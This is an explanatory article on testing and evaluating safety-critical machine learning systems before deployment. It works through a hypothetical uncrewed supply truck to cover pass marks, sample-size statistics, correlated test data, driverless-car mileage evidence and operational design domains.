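# Testing and evaluating safety-critical machine learning systems before deployment

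## What testing before deployment involves and why machine learning changes it

A machine learning system is safety-critical when its errors can injure people or destroy property. Examples include obstacle detectors in vehicles, collision avoidance advisers in aircraft, software that reads medical images and military target recognisers. Before deployment, builders and buyers need to find out through test and evaluation how often the system fails, in what conditions and with what consequences. Testing means measuring how the system behaves, and evaluation means judging what the measurements imply for a decision, such as whether to correct a fault or put the system into service. This distinction predates machine learning. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), similarly describes testing as collecting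 data and evaluation as comparing expected with actual performance to support a decision.

### The supply truck

In a hypothetical example, a contractor builds an uncrewed truck, and a government buys it to carry supplies between depots. All figures for the truck are illustrative. A camera films the road ahead, and a machine learning model processes each picture and marks any people in the truck's path. When the model detects a person, braking software stops the truck. A separate radar measures the distance to objects ahead and can also trigger the brakes.

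The truck's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which its makers intend it to work, might be gravel roads and depot yards, day and night, in dry weather or rain, at up to 40 km/h.

The model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, here pictures into reports of people. The system is the whole product in use: the camera, model, radar, braking software, vehicle and the staff who supervise it. Their failures need to be counted separately. If the model misses a person but the radar stops the truck, only the model has failed. If the model finds the person but its report reaches the brakes half a second late, the model may pass its own test even though the truck hits the person.

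### How a model learns from examples

In ordinary programming a person writes a procedure as code, while in machine learning developers run a process that derives the procedure from examples. To train the truck's model, the contractor collects many thousands of road pictures, and workers draw a box around every person in them. These boxes, called labels, are the right answers for training. The model is a mathematical formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Models that process images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams.

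Training repeats a short cycle. The model turns a picture into an output, a set of predicted boxes. A formula called the objective function scores how far those boxes depart from the labels. A learning algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in a direction that should improve the score, and the cycle starts again with more pictures until the score stops improving. In symbols, let f(x; θ) be the output for picture x with parameters θ, let y be the label, and let L be the penalty for a wrong output. Training seeks the θ that makes this average small over the n training pictures:

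(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

No one writes down what a person looks like. Because a model's score is an average, the model can score well overall and still fail badly on a few pictures. The Department of Defense expects testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, since the errors of many such models follow no predictable statistical distribution.

Developers divide their labelled pictures into three groups. They use training data to fit the model's parameters, validation data to tune the training settings and choose between versions, and test data to measure the finished version. They typically reserve 10 to 30 percent of the collection for testing. The separation exposes overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training pictures and then does worse on new ones. Validation data cannot supply the final measurement, because when a developer keeps the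 version that scored best out of twenty, its score is partly due to luck.

Who holds the data also matters. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a process for safety-critical models in which developers have only the training set during learning, and independent testers must verify the model before deployment. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), military programmes also keep a fourth kind of data, independent test data, which the developer never sees.

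### Verification, validation and the kinds of test

Validation also has a meaning separate from its use in "validation data", and engineers usually pair it with verification. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines verification as assessing how well a system meets a specification requirement, and validation as assessing whether it meets the sponsor's operational need in the most realistic environment achievable. Suppose the truck's specification calls for detecting a standing adult at 50 metres, and the truck passes verification because it does so reliably. If depot workers spend much of the day crouching beside vehicles and the model often misses crouching people, the truck still fails validation, because the specification doesn't require it to detect them.

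Contractor testing is any testing done by the company that builds the system. Developmental testing is done during development to find faults and check the design against its specification. Operational testing has typical users run the system in realistic conditions to see whether it does its job. These terms can overlap. For example, when the truck's builder runs track trials to find braking faults, the trials are both contractor and developmental testing.

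The Air Force traditionally kept developmental and operational testing of aircraft separate. An aircraft that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing, and one that passed was cleared for use. According to the National Academies, this arrangement worked well for most Air Force weapons for some 70 years but fails for AI, because developers must keep retraining and re-testing a model as conditions change.

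### Why methods for ordinary software fall short

The truck's braking software contains a rule that applies the brakes when the radar distance falls below the stopping distance. If the truck brakes too late in a trial, an engineer can look for the faulty line, correct it and run the trial again. The code also shows which inputs the program treats alike, so a tester can try a few values on each side of the threshold and reason about the rest.

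*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind conventional software testing, deterministic behaviour and well-defined test oracles, and says that machine learning violates both. Deterministic behaviour means that the same input always produces the same output. A test oracle is a source of right answers against which to check outputs. The problem is narrower for the truck, because people can look at a picture and say whether it contains a person, so an oracle exists, though it requires labour. A finished model also normally returns the same output for exactly the same picture. But no two passes down a track yield exactly the same picture, and the Department of Defense warns that testers may be unable to reproduce a test at the level of the model's input. Several training runs on the same data can also produce different models, as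 the department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* notes.

Rule-based AI avoids most of these problems. The Department of Defense calls it procedural AI, and its guidance excludes systems that use only this kind. The category includes expert systems, theorem provers and conventional grammar checkers, which all run procedures that people wrote in readable programming languages and can follow. To a tester, such a program is "just software", with all the usual testing difficulties and no new ones.

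For learned models, by contrast, the department gives five reasons why traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible:

- Model outputs are unpredictable in practice.
- Small changes in input can change the output sharply.
- Some models are complex and opaque.
- The parameters are very numerous.
- Behaviour depends in complex ways on the training data.

It adds that configurations change quickly, so that a test result may soon describe a version no longer in use.

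Engineers usually correct a software fault by finding the faulty line and editing it, but they can't do this with a machine learning model because it is opaque and has so many parameters. When the truck's model misses a person in a ditch, an engineer who opens the model finds only numbers, and no single one stands for ditches or for people. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the main difficulties of testing such systems, since people often cannot interpret logic that an algorithm has drawn from data and so struggle to debug it. Diagnostic tools can estimate which parts of a picture most influenced an output, which may hint at a cause but doesn't give the engineer a line to edit. The usual remedy is to add pictures of people in ditches to the training data and retrain. Retraining can change any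 of the parameters, including those behind outputs that were already right, so testers have to repeat their earlier tests to find what the change has broken, which engineers call regression testing.

The same gap upsets the standard development plan, which engineers often draw as a V. They break the system's requirements into increasingly specific requirements for its parts down one side, then join the parts together and check each stage up the other. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) reports safety researcher Philip Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the V because it is probabilistic, while the method requires rigour. For the truck, the lowest level of the V would need an exact account of how a person appears to a camera. Nobody can write one, so the contractor has labelled pictures instead.

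**Testers cannot safely infer how a model will behave between test points.** Nor can they test every combination of conditions, which is also true of ordinary software. Suppose ten conditions affect whether the truck's model finds a person, among them light, rain, distance, clothing and posture, and each has five settings. There are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. At one minute each, the trials would take more than eighteen years.

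Engineers usually test a system under some conditions and infer how it will behave under the rest. If they measure the truck's stopping distance from 20 km/h and from 40 km/h, they can use physics to estimate roughly what it will be from 30. They also know where behaviour stops changing smoothly. The Department of Defense gives two examples. Aircraft performance can change rapidly near the speed of sound, and two-way voice communication degrades sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds.

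No theory identifies such places for a trained model. The truck's camera model might detect a person at 30 metres and at 50 but miss the same person at 40, because a shadow falls differently. Failures can occur intermittently anywhere within the operating conditions rather than gathering at the edges, where a tester would think to look. Standard statistical test plans assume that behaviour changes continuously between the chosen points, so they tend to make a model look more predictable than it is. This is the department's most important argument, because it means testers can no longer rely on the inference that made partial testing good enough. How far the argument goes is less settled. The guidebook treats comprehensive testing as infeasible for many AI components, while the department's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, calls it only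 "very challenging".

**Faults in the data.** A learned model can also fail because of its training data, even when the code has no errors. If the contractor photographs only its own staff, who all wear high-visibility vests, the model may learn to detect vests rather than people. It will still score well if the test pictures come from the same yard, but it could then miss a soldier in camouflage. The Department of Defense makes the general point that unrepresentative training data will probably make a model ineffective, yet the model may look effective if the test data are also unrealistic. Testers therefore have to examine the data as well as the model, a task with no close equivalent in testing the radar rule.

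Retraining a model on new data changes its performance, and nobody can generally predict how or by how much. Evaluators must then decide whether evidence about one version still holds for the next. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that certification based solely on a snapshot before deployment suits such systems poorly. How much this matters depends on the system's design. If a contractor freezes a truck's model before delivery, the test results still describe that model until the next update, though the roads and people around the truck may change. A model that keeps learning in service will come to differ from the version that was tested.

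Some of these difficulties predate machine learning. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, points out that operating systems, databases and distributed systems have long behaved in ways that nobody could have predicted from their components. It also blames the belief that machine learning is wholly new for a widespread retreat from requirements engineering, the discipline of specifying what a system must do. The truck's buyer still needs a written statement of when the truck must stop, and even proof that the model meets its specification would not show how the model, radar and brakes behave together. The older disciplines are still necessary for a learned model, but they are not sufficient, because they don't let testers infer how the model will behave between the points they have tested.

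Official rules for testing AI-enabled systems are still incomplete. The Department of Defense has had a manual of required procedures for operational testing of these systems since December 2024. For developmental testing, the responsible office says on the department's website that formally approved policy is not yet available, and it refers readers to guidance in the meantime.

### The order of the work

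The work on the truck follows roughly the order below, although a failure at a late step can mean returning to an early one.

1. The government sets a pass mark, the rate of failure it will tolerate, and works out how many tests it would take to show that the truck meets it.
2. Contractor and government build test data that reflect the conditions of use, including the rare ones.
3. The contractor trains, tests, corrects and retrains the model in repeated rounds.
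4. Testers search on purpose for failures that the ordinary test data miss.
5. Testers join the model to the radar, brakes and vehicle, and test the whole truck with the people who will use it.
6. The government decides whether the evidence is enough to deploy.

At each step the two parties also have to settle who runs the tests, and whose data, computers, simulators and test ranges they use.

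## Setting the pass mark and the number of tests

The truck's camera model will sometimes miss a person, so the government has to decide how often it can accept that. Because this limit depends on what happens after a miss, the government sets it by starting from accidents and working back to the model. A second calculation then gives the number of tests needed to show that the model meets the limit.

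### From an accident rate to a miss rate

Aircraft engineers already work this way with hardware. They list the ways a function can fail and grade each failure by the worst effect it could credibly cause. Regulators set a maximum probability for each grade. A minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, is allowed once in 1,000 flight hours. The engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the component faults that could combine to cause the failure, and divide the permitted probability among the components. They have traditionally left software out of this calculation and relied on a rigorous development process instead. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) includes a learned model in the calculation.

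Pai's example is a system that uses a camera model to detect "No Entry" signs and warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches one. A missing warning ranks as minor because the pilots are also looking out for signs. Pai allows the model 4 missed signs per 10,000 flights, based on an earlier safety assessment, then halves this to 2 per 10,000 taxi operations on the assumption that an average flight passes two signs.

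For the truck, suppose the government will tolerate one collision with a person per million hours of driving. No formula supplies that number, which is a judgement about acceptable harm. Suppose also that a person is in the truck's path once per 100 hours, or 10,000 times in a million hours. At most one encounter in 10,000 may then end in a collision. The truck hits the person only if the camera and the radar both miss, which gives this condition:

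(camera's miss rate) × (radar's miss rate when the camera has missed) ≤ 1/10,000

If the truck has no radar, the camera may miss at most 1 person in 10,000. Adding a radar that misses 1 in 100, independently of the camera, raises the camera's limit to 1 in 100.

A buyer is most likely to overlook the limit between these two. Suppose the truck may meet wet fog, which its operational design domain doesn't mention, and the fog hides people from the camera and leaves a film of water over the radar. The radar might miss only 1 person in 100 overall but 20 percent of the people the camera misses. The camera's limit is then 1 in 2,000, twenty times stricter than the limit for independent sensors. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a report on testing obstacle detectors for trains, gives lightning and storm damage as an example of the same problem. They can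 occur separately but often occur together, and risk models often leave out the connection.

Engineers can look for shared causes by tracing each hazard back to the conditions that could cause it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, did this for a self-parking car. They started with the car failing to detect an object and worked back to rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun and the car's speed. They then set measurable limits for these conditions, such as five visibility bands for fog. If the truck's engineers did the same for the camera and the radar, any condition on both lists could make the two fail together. The lists wouldn't show how often that happens, so somebody would still have to measure the 20 percent.

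The truck's limits also assume that the brakes never fail and that a timely report always prevents a collision. If the brakes failed in 1 encounter in 20,000, brake failures would account for half of the permitted collisions, and the camera's limit with an independent radar would fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The limit also depends on how often people step in front of the truck. If they did so once per 10 hours instead of once per 100, the 1 percent limit would fall to 0.1 percent.

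### The number of encounters

Suppose the camera's limit is 1 percent and testers stage a series of encounters. If the model's true miss rate is p, the chance that it detects the person in all of n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want a series long enough that a model with a miss rate of 1 percent or worse would get through it at most 5 percent of the time. They set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solve for n:

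n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 this gives 299 encounters after rounding up. For small p the number is close to 3/p, so a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many tests.

| Radar | Camera may miss | Encounters needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 1 in 100, independently of the camera | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Fails in 20% of the encounters the camera misses | 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 |
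| None fitted | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Engineers describe such a result as 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below the limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that a system with a miss rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of producing a record this clean. This is easily misread as a 95 percent probability that the model is good enough.

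A plan that allows no misses needs the fewest encounters, but a contractor's model can easily fail it even when the model is better than required. A model that misses 0.5 percent of people, half the 1 percent limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. Even a model that misses 0.1 percent fails about one time in four. Testers can allow some misses if they run more encounters. They need 473 for one permitted miss and 628 for two. They have to fix both numbers in advance, because extending the series after a miss gives a bad model a second chance to pass.

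Wiesbrock gives a formula that protects both parties. Let p₀ be the limit and p the miss rate that the contractor expects to achieve. Let α be the accepted chance of failing a model that really is at p, and β the accepted chance of passing one that is at p₀. With z standing for the corresponding points on the normal curve, the number of encounters is:

n ≥ [z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p − p₀)²

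If the truck's limit is 1 percent, the contractor expects 0.5 percent, and the parties accept a 20 percent risk of failing a good model and a 5 percent risk of passing a bad one, they need about 1,990 encounters. The model could then miss around a dozen people and still pass. This test is fairer than the one with 299 encounters but needs more than six times as many, so it is worth agreeing on the number before anyone signs a contract.

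Testers can't practically reach any of these numbers by driving around and waiting for encounters. At one encounter per 100 hours, a single truck would need nearly three and a half years of continuous driving to meet 299 encounters, and about 340 years to meet 29,956. Testers therefore have to stage most encounters or take them from recordings, and these cases may not match real use.

Fitting a radar reduces the camera's test from 29,956 encounters to 299 only if the radar detects 99 percent of the people whom the camera misses. To show that at the same level of confidence, testers would need 299 camera misses with no radar failure among them. A camera that misses 1 percent of people takes about 30,000 encounters to produce 299 misses, so testers would need about as many encounters as they would without the radar. They can collect the misses faster by creating conditions in which they know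 the camera performs poorly, but they cannot assume that the sensors are independent and also claim to have tested the truck as a whole.

### Why video frames are not separate tests

Pictures from the same encounter are not independent tests, because they show the same person in the same clothes, against the same background and in the same light. If the model can find that person in one picture, it can probably do so in the next. If the truck's camera takes 20 pictures a second, a five-second encounter yields 100 pictures, and a contractor might argue that 300 correct detections from just three encounters satisfy the requirement for 299.

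Statisticians estimate the effect with a standard correction. If each encounter supplies m pictures, and results from the same encounter have correlation ρ, then n pictures carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 pictures per encounter and a correlation of 0.8, the contractor's 300 pictures carry less information than four independent ones.

Pai's aircraft example shows how much can depend on whether errors are independent. The warning system examines 12 images of each sign and raises the alert if the model finds the sign in at least six. Its limit is 2 missed signs in 10,000. If errors in the 12 images were independent, the system would stay within that limit even if the model missed the sign in 12.4 percent of single images, because seven or more misses would be rare. Pai requires a slightly lower miss rate, 10 percent. But if glare from a low sun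 spoiled all 12 images together, a model that missed 10 percent of images would also miss 10 percent of signs, 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that the independence assumption is used only to write the requirement and that testers must verify the finished component on realistic sequences. This works if the testers count missed signs. If they check only the 10 percent figure for single images, a model could pass and still break the safety limit from which that figure was derived. Pai also calculates that 26,393 images would be enough to keep the measured error within 1.2 percentage points of the true error with 99.9 percent probability, but this calculation also assumes independent images.

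For the truck, each encounter should count as one result, which is whether the model reported the person in time. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use a similar unit for a safety monitor in a driverless car. They count each decision to intervene or not, rather than each reading from a camera or other sensor, and warn that even successive decisions may be linked. Encounters can be linked too. If the same worker in an orange jacket walks in front of the truck 299 times on a sunny afternoon, the testers learn little about how well the model detects anyone else.

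### Counting evidence from before the test

The figure of 299 does not account for what the contractor knew before the test. The contractor may have simulated thousands of encounters or built similar systems that worked well, and Bayesian methods allow that evidence to shorten the trial. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible miss rate, which is the prior, and then updates those probabilities with the test results to get the posterior. The posterior gives the probability that the model meets the limit, which is what most people wrongly think ordinary confidence means.

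The weak point is the prior, because a full prior assigns a probability to every possible miss rate and nobody knows that much. Assessors often choose a curve that looks plausible or makes the algebra easy, but Zhao and colleagues argue that this adds unjustified assumptions. These assumptions do little harm when the data are plentiful, but safety tests often record no failures, and the conclusion then depends heavily on the curve.

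Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the assessor for much less. The assessor states a probability θ that the system meets an engineering goal ε, which must be stricter than the required limit p. The method then searches all the priors that agree with this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. After n tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is at least:

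θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a good system only just meets the goal and a bad one is only just over the limit, where it is hardest to detect.

Suppose the limit on the truck's miss rate is 1 percent and the contractor aims for 0.1 percent. If the government is 90 percent sure beforehand that the contractor has succeeded, it will be 95 percent sure that the truck meets the limit after 83 encounters without a miss. If it is only 10 percent sure beforehand, it will need 569 such encounters, nearly twice as many as the ordinary formula requires.

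An obvious objection is that the conclusion can depend mostly on the prior. In the favourable case, the government starts at 90 percent confidence and finishes at 95, so the trial adds only five points. If it had started at 95, it would have needed no trial. The conservative method guards against hidden assumptions about the shape of the curve, but not against an error in the 90 percent figure itself. Most of the evidence for that figure comes from the contractor, who wants the truck to pass.

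Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the number on the fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that later proved as safe as their makers expected. Their case for a strong prior relies mainly on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can check by established methods. The truck's radar braking rule fits that description much better than its camera model does. The government could reasonably give the contractor credit for the braking rule and still insist on all 299 encounters for the camera. One of the paper's authors has since defended the general approach in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking abundant precautions first. In the same post, the author complains that people still claim high levels of safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

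Doubts about independence can weaken the conclusion more than a weak prior does. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models tests in which one failure changes the chance that the next test fails. Salako and Muhammad apply a related model to driverless cars. They find that if the assessor has any doubt that the tests are independent, a growing run of successes at first raises confidence but eventually lowers it towards zero. A very long run without failure may mean only that conditions have stayed easy, and this explanation becomes more plausible the longer the run lasts, so more encounters in the same dry yard would not remove the doubt.

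Testers should also record whether each error was a missed danger or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad found that treating all errors alike could make an assessor far too optimistic, even when it is meant to be cautious. In one of their examples, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of error needs about 10 trillion further successes to regain the same confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who doesn't. Under weaker prior knowledge, no number of successes is enough. Salako and Muhammad call these targets illustrative, and they are far stricter than the truck's, but listing missed people and needless stops separately in the truck's test log takes little effort and should be done.

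### The driving-miles argument

Kalra and Paddock also used the zero-failure formula in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 rate for US drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, according to a passage from the report that Smith (2018) quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers. At the time of the report, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to a statement by Paddock quoted in Fortune (2016).

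Showing that the cars are better than people takes far more driving than showing that they are no worse. RAND estimated that it would take about 5 billion miles to show a 20 percent improvement in the death rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) points out that this estimate, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, relied on the normal curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are very rare. The zero-failure formula doesn't need that approximation but still gives hundreds of millions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

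Zhao and colleagues reworked the problem with their conservative method and found that if assessors were already 90 percent sure that a car was a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death would support the claim that it was at least as safe as they are. If the assessors were only 10 percent sure, it would take 476 million. Changing the software means more miles are needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. Zhao and colleagues relax this when there is good reason to think the new version is no worse. After 69 million miles without a death in the old version, assessors who are 99 percent sure that the new one is no worse need about 19 million more. Assessors who are 80 percent sure need about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because they now rely on a weaker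 belief about how two versions compare instead of strong evidence about one car. The truck's contractor would have the same problem after each retraining.

Driverless fleets have since covered distances that were out of reach in 2016. The driverless taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes per million miles that caused serious injury or death, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That works out to about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Luck cannot explain a gap this large. Even if Waymo's long-run average were nearly nine such crashes over that distance, it would have three or fewer only about one time in forty, and nine would still be less than a sixth of the human figure.

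Independent researchers have found a smaller but still substantial advantage. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The institute's researchers read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers', and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. Its overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

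The fleets needed fewer miles than RAND estimated to show a difference from human drivers because they measured injury crashes, which are far more common than deaths, and because the difference was much larger than 20 percent. It is still unclear how they compare on deaths alone. Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths and the car doesn't change. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its miles span successive software releases.

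The record is also narrow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo says that its cities have no appreciable snow. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage. Above all, Waymo gathered these miles by carrying passengers, after it had decided on other evidence that the cars were safe enough to release. It describes its road record as a check made afterwards. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release therefore still holds, and it applies to the truck's buyer, who has no fleet in service.

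### Pass marks that mislead

A model can meet a precise pass mark set in a contract without making anyone safer, usually because the pass mark is based on overall accuracy. If a person is in front of the truck for five seconds in every 100 hours, people appear in about 1 in 72,000 of the camera's pictures, so a model that never reports anybody would be more than 99.99 percent accurate.

Accuracy also counts a missed person and a needless stop as equal errors, although a miss can kill someone and a needless stop usually delays work by only a few minutes. The contract therefore needs a separate limit for each. If it limited only misses, the contractor could pass the test with a model so sensitive that constant needless stops made the truck unusable.

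Even a system that meets its limit on misses can have a serious fault if the limit applies only to the average. Suppose the camera misses 0.5 percent of standing people and 5 percent of crouching people, and that one person in ten is crouching. The average is 0.95 percent, just inside the 1 percent limit, but workers who crouch beside vehicles are ten times as likely to be missed as those who stand. Wiesbrock gives a similar example in which a train's detector may miss at most 1 person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people far less often than that and dark-skinned people at twice that rate, yet the average is still about the limit. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately. Each group then needs its own 299 encounters, so ten groups would need 2,990. A buyer therefore has to choose the groups carefully, starting with those identified in the hazard analysis.

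Buyers who ask for a system that is "as good as a human" to avoid setting a number still have to say which human. Waymo compares its cars with all the drivers in the areas where it operates, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. This is a fair test of whether the cars improve on the present situation. For some other purposes, the company uses a stricter comparison, with an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

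Human crash rates also vary by place. Human drivers have 0.10 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles in Waymo's Phoenix benchmark and 0.39 in its San Francisco one, so a car that matched San Francisco's drivers would have nearly four times the serious crash rate of Phoenix's. Rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. Across the United States, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that compared its own rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes would make its cars look much worse than they are.

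For the truck, the human baseline might be a trained, alert soldier driving the same routes at the same speed. The government would then need that soldier's collision rate, but its records may not cover enough driving to estimate it. Twenty drivers who each drove 2,000 hours a year for ten years would accumulate 400,000 hours. Even if they had never hit anyone, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit, with 95 percent confidence, of 7.5 people hit per million hours. That is more than seven times the rate the government was prepared to tolerate from the truck.

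## Building test data that represent the conditions of use

The truck's 299 encounters are good evidence about its miss rate in service only if they resemble the encounters it will have there. Engineers want such a data set to be representative, with conditions occurring in the same proportions as in use, and complete, with every relevant condition and combination of conditions included, however rare. Small sets are seldom both. If testers draw 299 encounters at random from a year of service, the proportions will be roughly right but most of the rare combinations will be missing, and adding them on purpose will distort the proportions.

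Testers first write a list of the conditions in which the system will be used. They then find out how often each condition occurs, collect and label data, compare the data with the list and the frequencies, and fill the gaps.

### Writing down the operational design domain

So far the truck's operational design domain is a single sentence about roads, light, weather and speed. Testers can't check a data set against it because it doesn't set measurable limits, such as how heavy the rain may be or how dark the night. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides such a description into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which records how the parameters affect one another. For example, a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn. The truck's taxonomy might include rainfall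 in millimetres per hour, light level, speed, and the distance, posture and clothing of the person ahead. Its ontology might record that dust rises only from dry gravel and that workers put their hoods up in rain.

Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, check training pictures of emergency vehicles against a second list, which covers picture quality. The truck's camera will sometimes have mud on the lens, motion blur or glare from a low sun, which a list of weather and road types would leave out.

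The original sentence doesn't mention fog, so whoever writes the list also has to decide whether to include it. The government can forbid driving in fog, but then the truck or its supervisors need a reliable way to recognise it. Alternatively, the government can add fog to the domain and pay for tests in those conditions.

Testers then divide each parameter into ranges, or bins. In ordinary software testing, a bin is narrow enough if every value in it should give the same test result, so that a trial at 10 km/h can stand for one at 20. Testers cannot assume this of a learned model, so Wiesbrock relaxes the rule and says they should keep dividing until the probability of failure is about the same for every case in a bin. If the truck's model misses crouching people more often when a wheel half hides them, testers need to split "crouching" into two bins. Wiesbrock admits that testers with realistic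 resources can hardly do this systematically, and recommends making the bins as fine as they can manage.

Experts usually write the list early in a project. They can often name the ranges, but Christensen and colleagues argue that they can hardly define some of the relations in advance, especially where weather is involved. Their alternative is to derive the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point with a bell-shaped function αᵢ around it, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The score of a new condition x combines these functions:

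α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

If the score reaches a set threshold, x lies inside the domain. The truck's buyer could apply this to logs from the crewed trucks that already drive the route, and might discover relations that no expert had thought of. But if those trucks stayed in the depot on foggy mornings, fog would fall outside the domain, although the new truck might still encounter it. The method also doesn't account for how many times the crewed trucks met each condition, so testers still have to find out how often each one occurs.

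### Finding how often each condition occurs

Wiesbrock shows why frequencies matter with a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94 percent. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 percent. Both measurements are correct, but the classifier would score 90.7 percent on randomly chosen cats and dogs in Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs.

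The share of crouching people in the test data can decide whether the truck passes. The earlier model misses 0.5 percent of standing people and 5 percent of crouching ones, so it just meets the 1 percent limit when one person in ten crouches. A contractor whose test data contain one crouching person in fifty would report a miss rate of 0.59 percent, and a government team that staged equal numbers of each would report 2.75 percent.

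Testers can correct such results afterwards if they know the true frequencies. They measure the miss rate μᵢ in each condition and weight it by φᵢ, the share of real encounters that happen in that condition:

overall miss rate = Σ φᵢ μᵢ

Both pet testers would have arrived at 90.7 percent if they had used the German proportions as weights. Wiesbrock points out two limits of this correction. It requires test cases from every condition that occurs in use, since weighting cannot replace a missing measurement. Testers must also recalculate their statistical confidence, because a heavily weighted condition with only a few cases makes the total less certain.

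The frequencies are often hard to get. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends four kinds of source, in order of preference: real-world data, data from a representative simulation, an assumption with a physical basis, and expert knowledge or an existing standard. If none of these is available, engineers should mark the frequency as undefined and investigate further. In every case they should record where the figure came from.

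For the truck, weather records would show how many hours of fog each depot has, but the testers need to know the share of encounters that happen in fog. If fog forms mostly at dawn, when the day shift walks across the yard, 3 percent of the hours might contain 5 percent of the encounters. The government would have to combine weather records with gate logs or yard camera footage to measure that share.

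Conditions also depend on one another, and a full table of every combination and its probability soon becomes too large to maintain. Wiesbrock proposes specifying how often each condition occurs by itself and describing the main dependencies, such as how temperature varies with the season, as simple functions. Software then computes the probabilities of the combinations. Wiesbrock calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology and suggests that a customer could attach it to a contract. A promise of 99 percent detection would then refer to a stated mix of conditions that both sides can inspect.

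### Collecting and labelling the data

Once testers know which encounters they need, they stage them or select them from recordings, and people label them. A strict pass mark leaves little room for labelling errors. Suppose labellers mark a person in 10,000 encounters, but in 50 of them the "person" is a fence post. A model that correctly ignores the posts and misses 0.5 percent of the real people will appear to miss about 100 people, or 1 percent, with half of those apparent misses caused by labelling errors.

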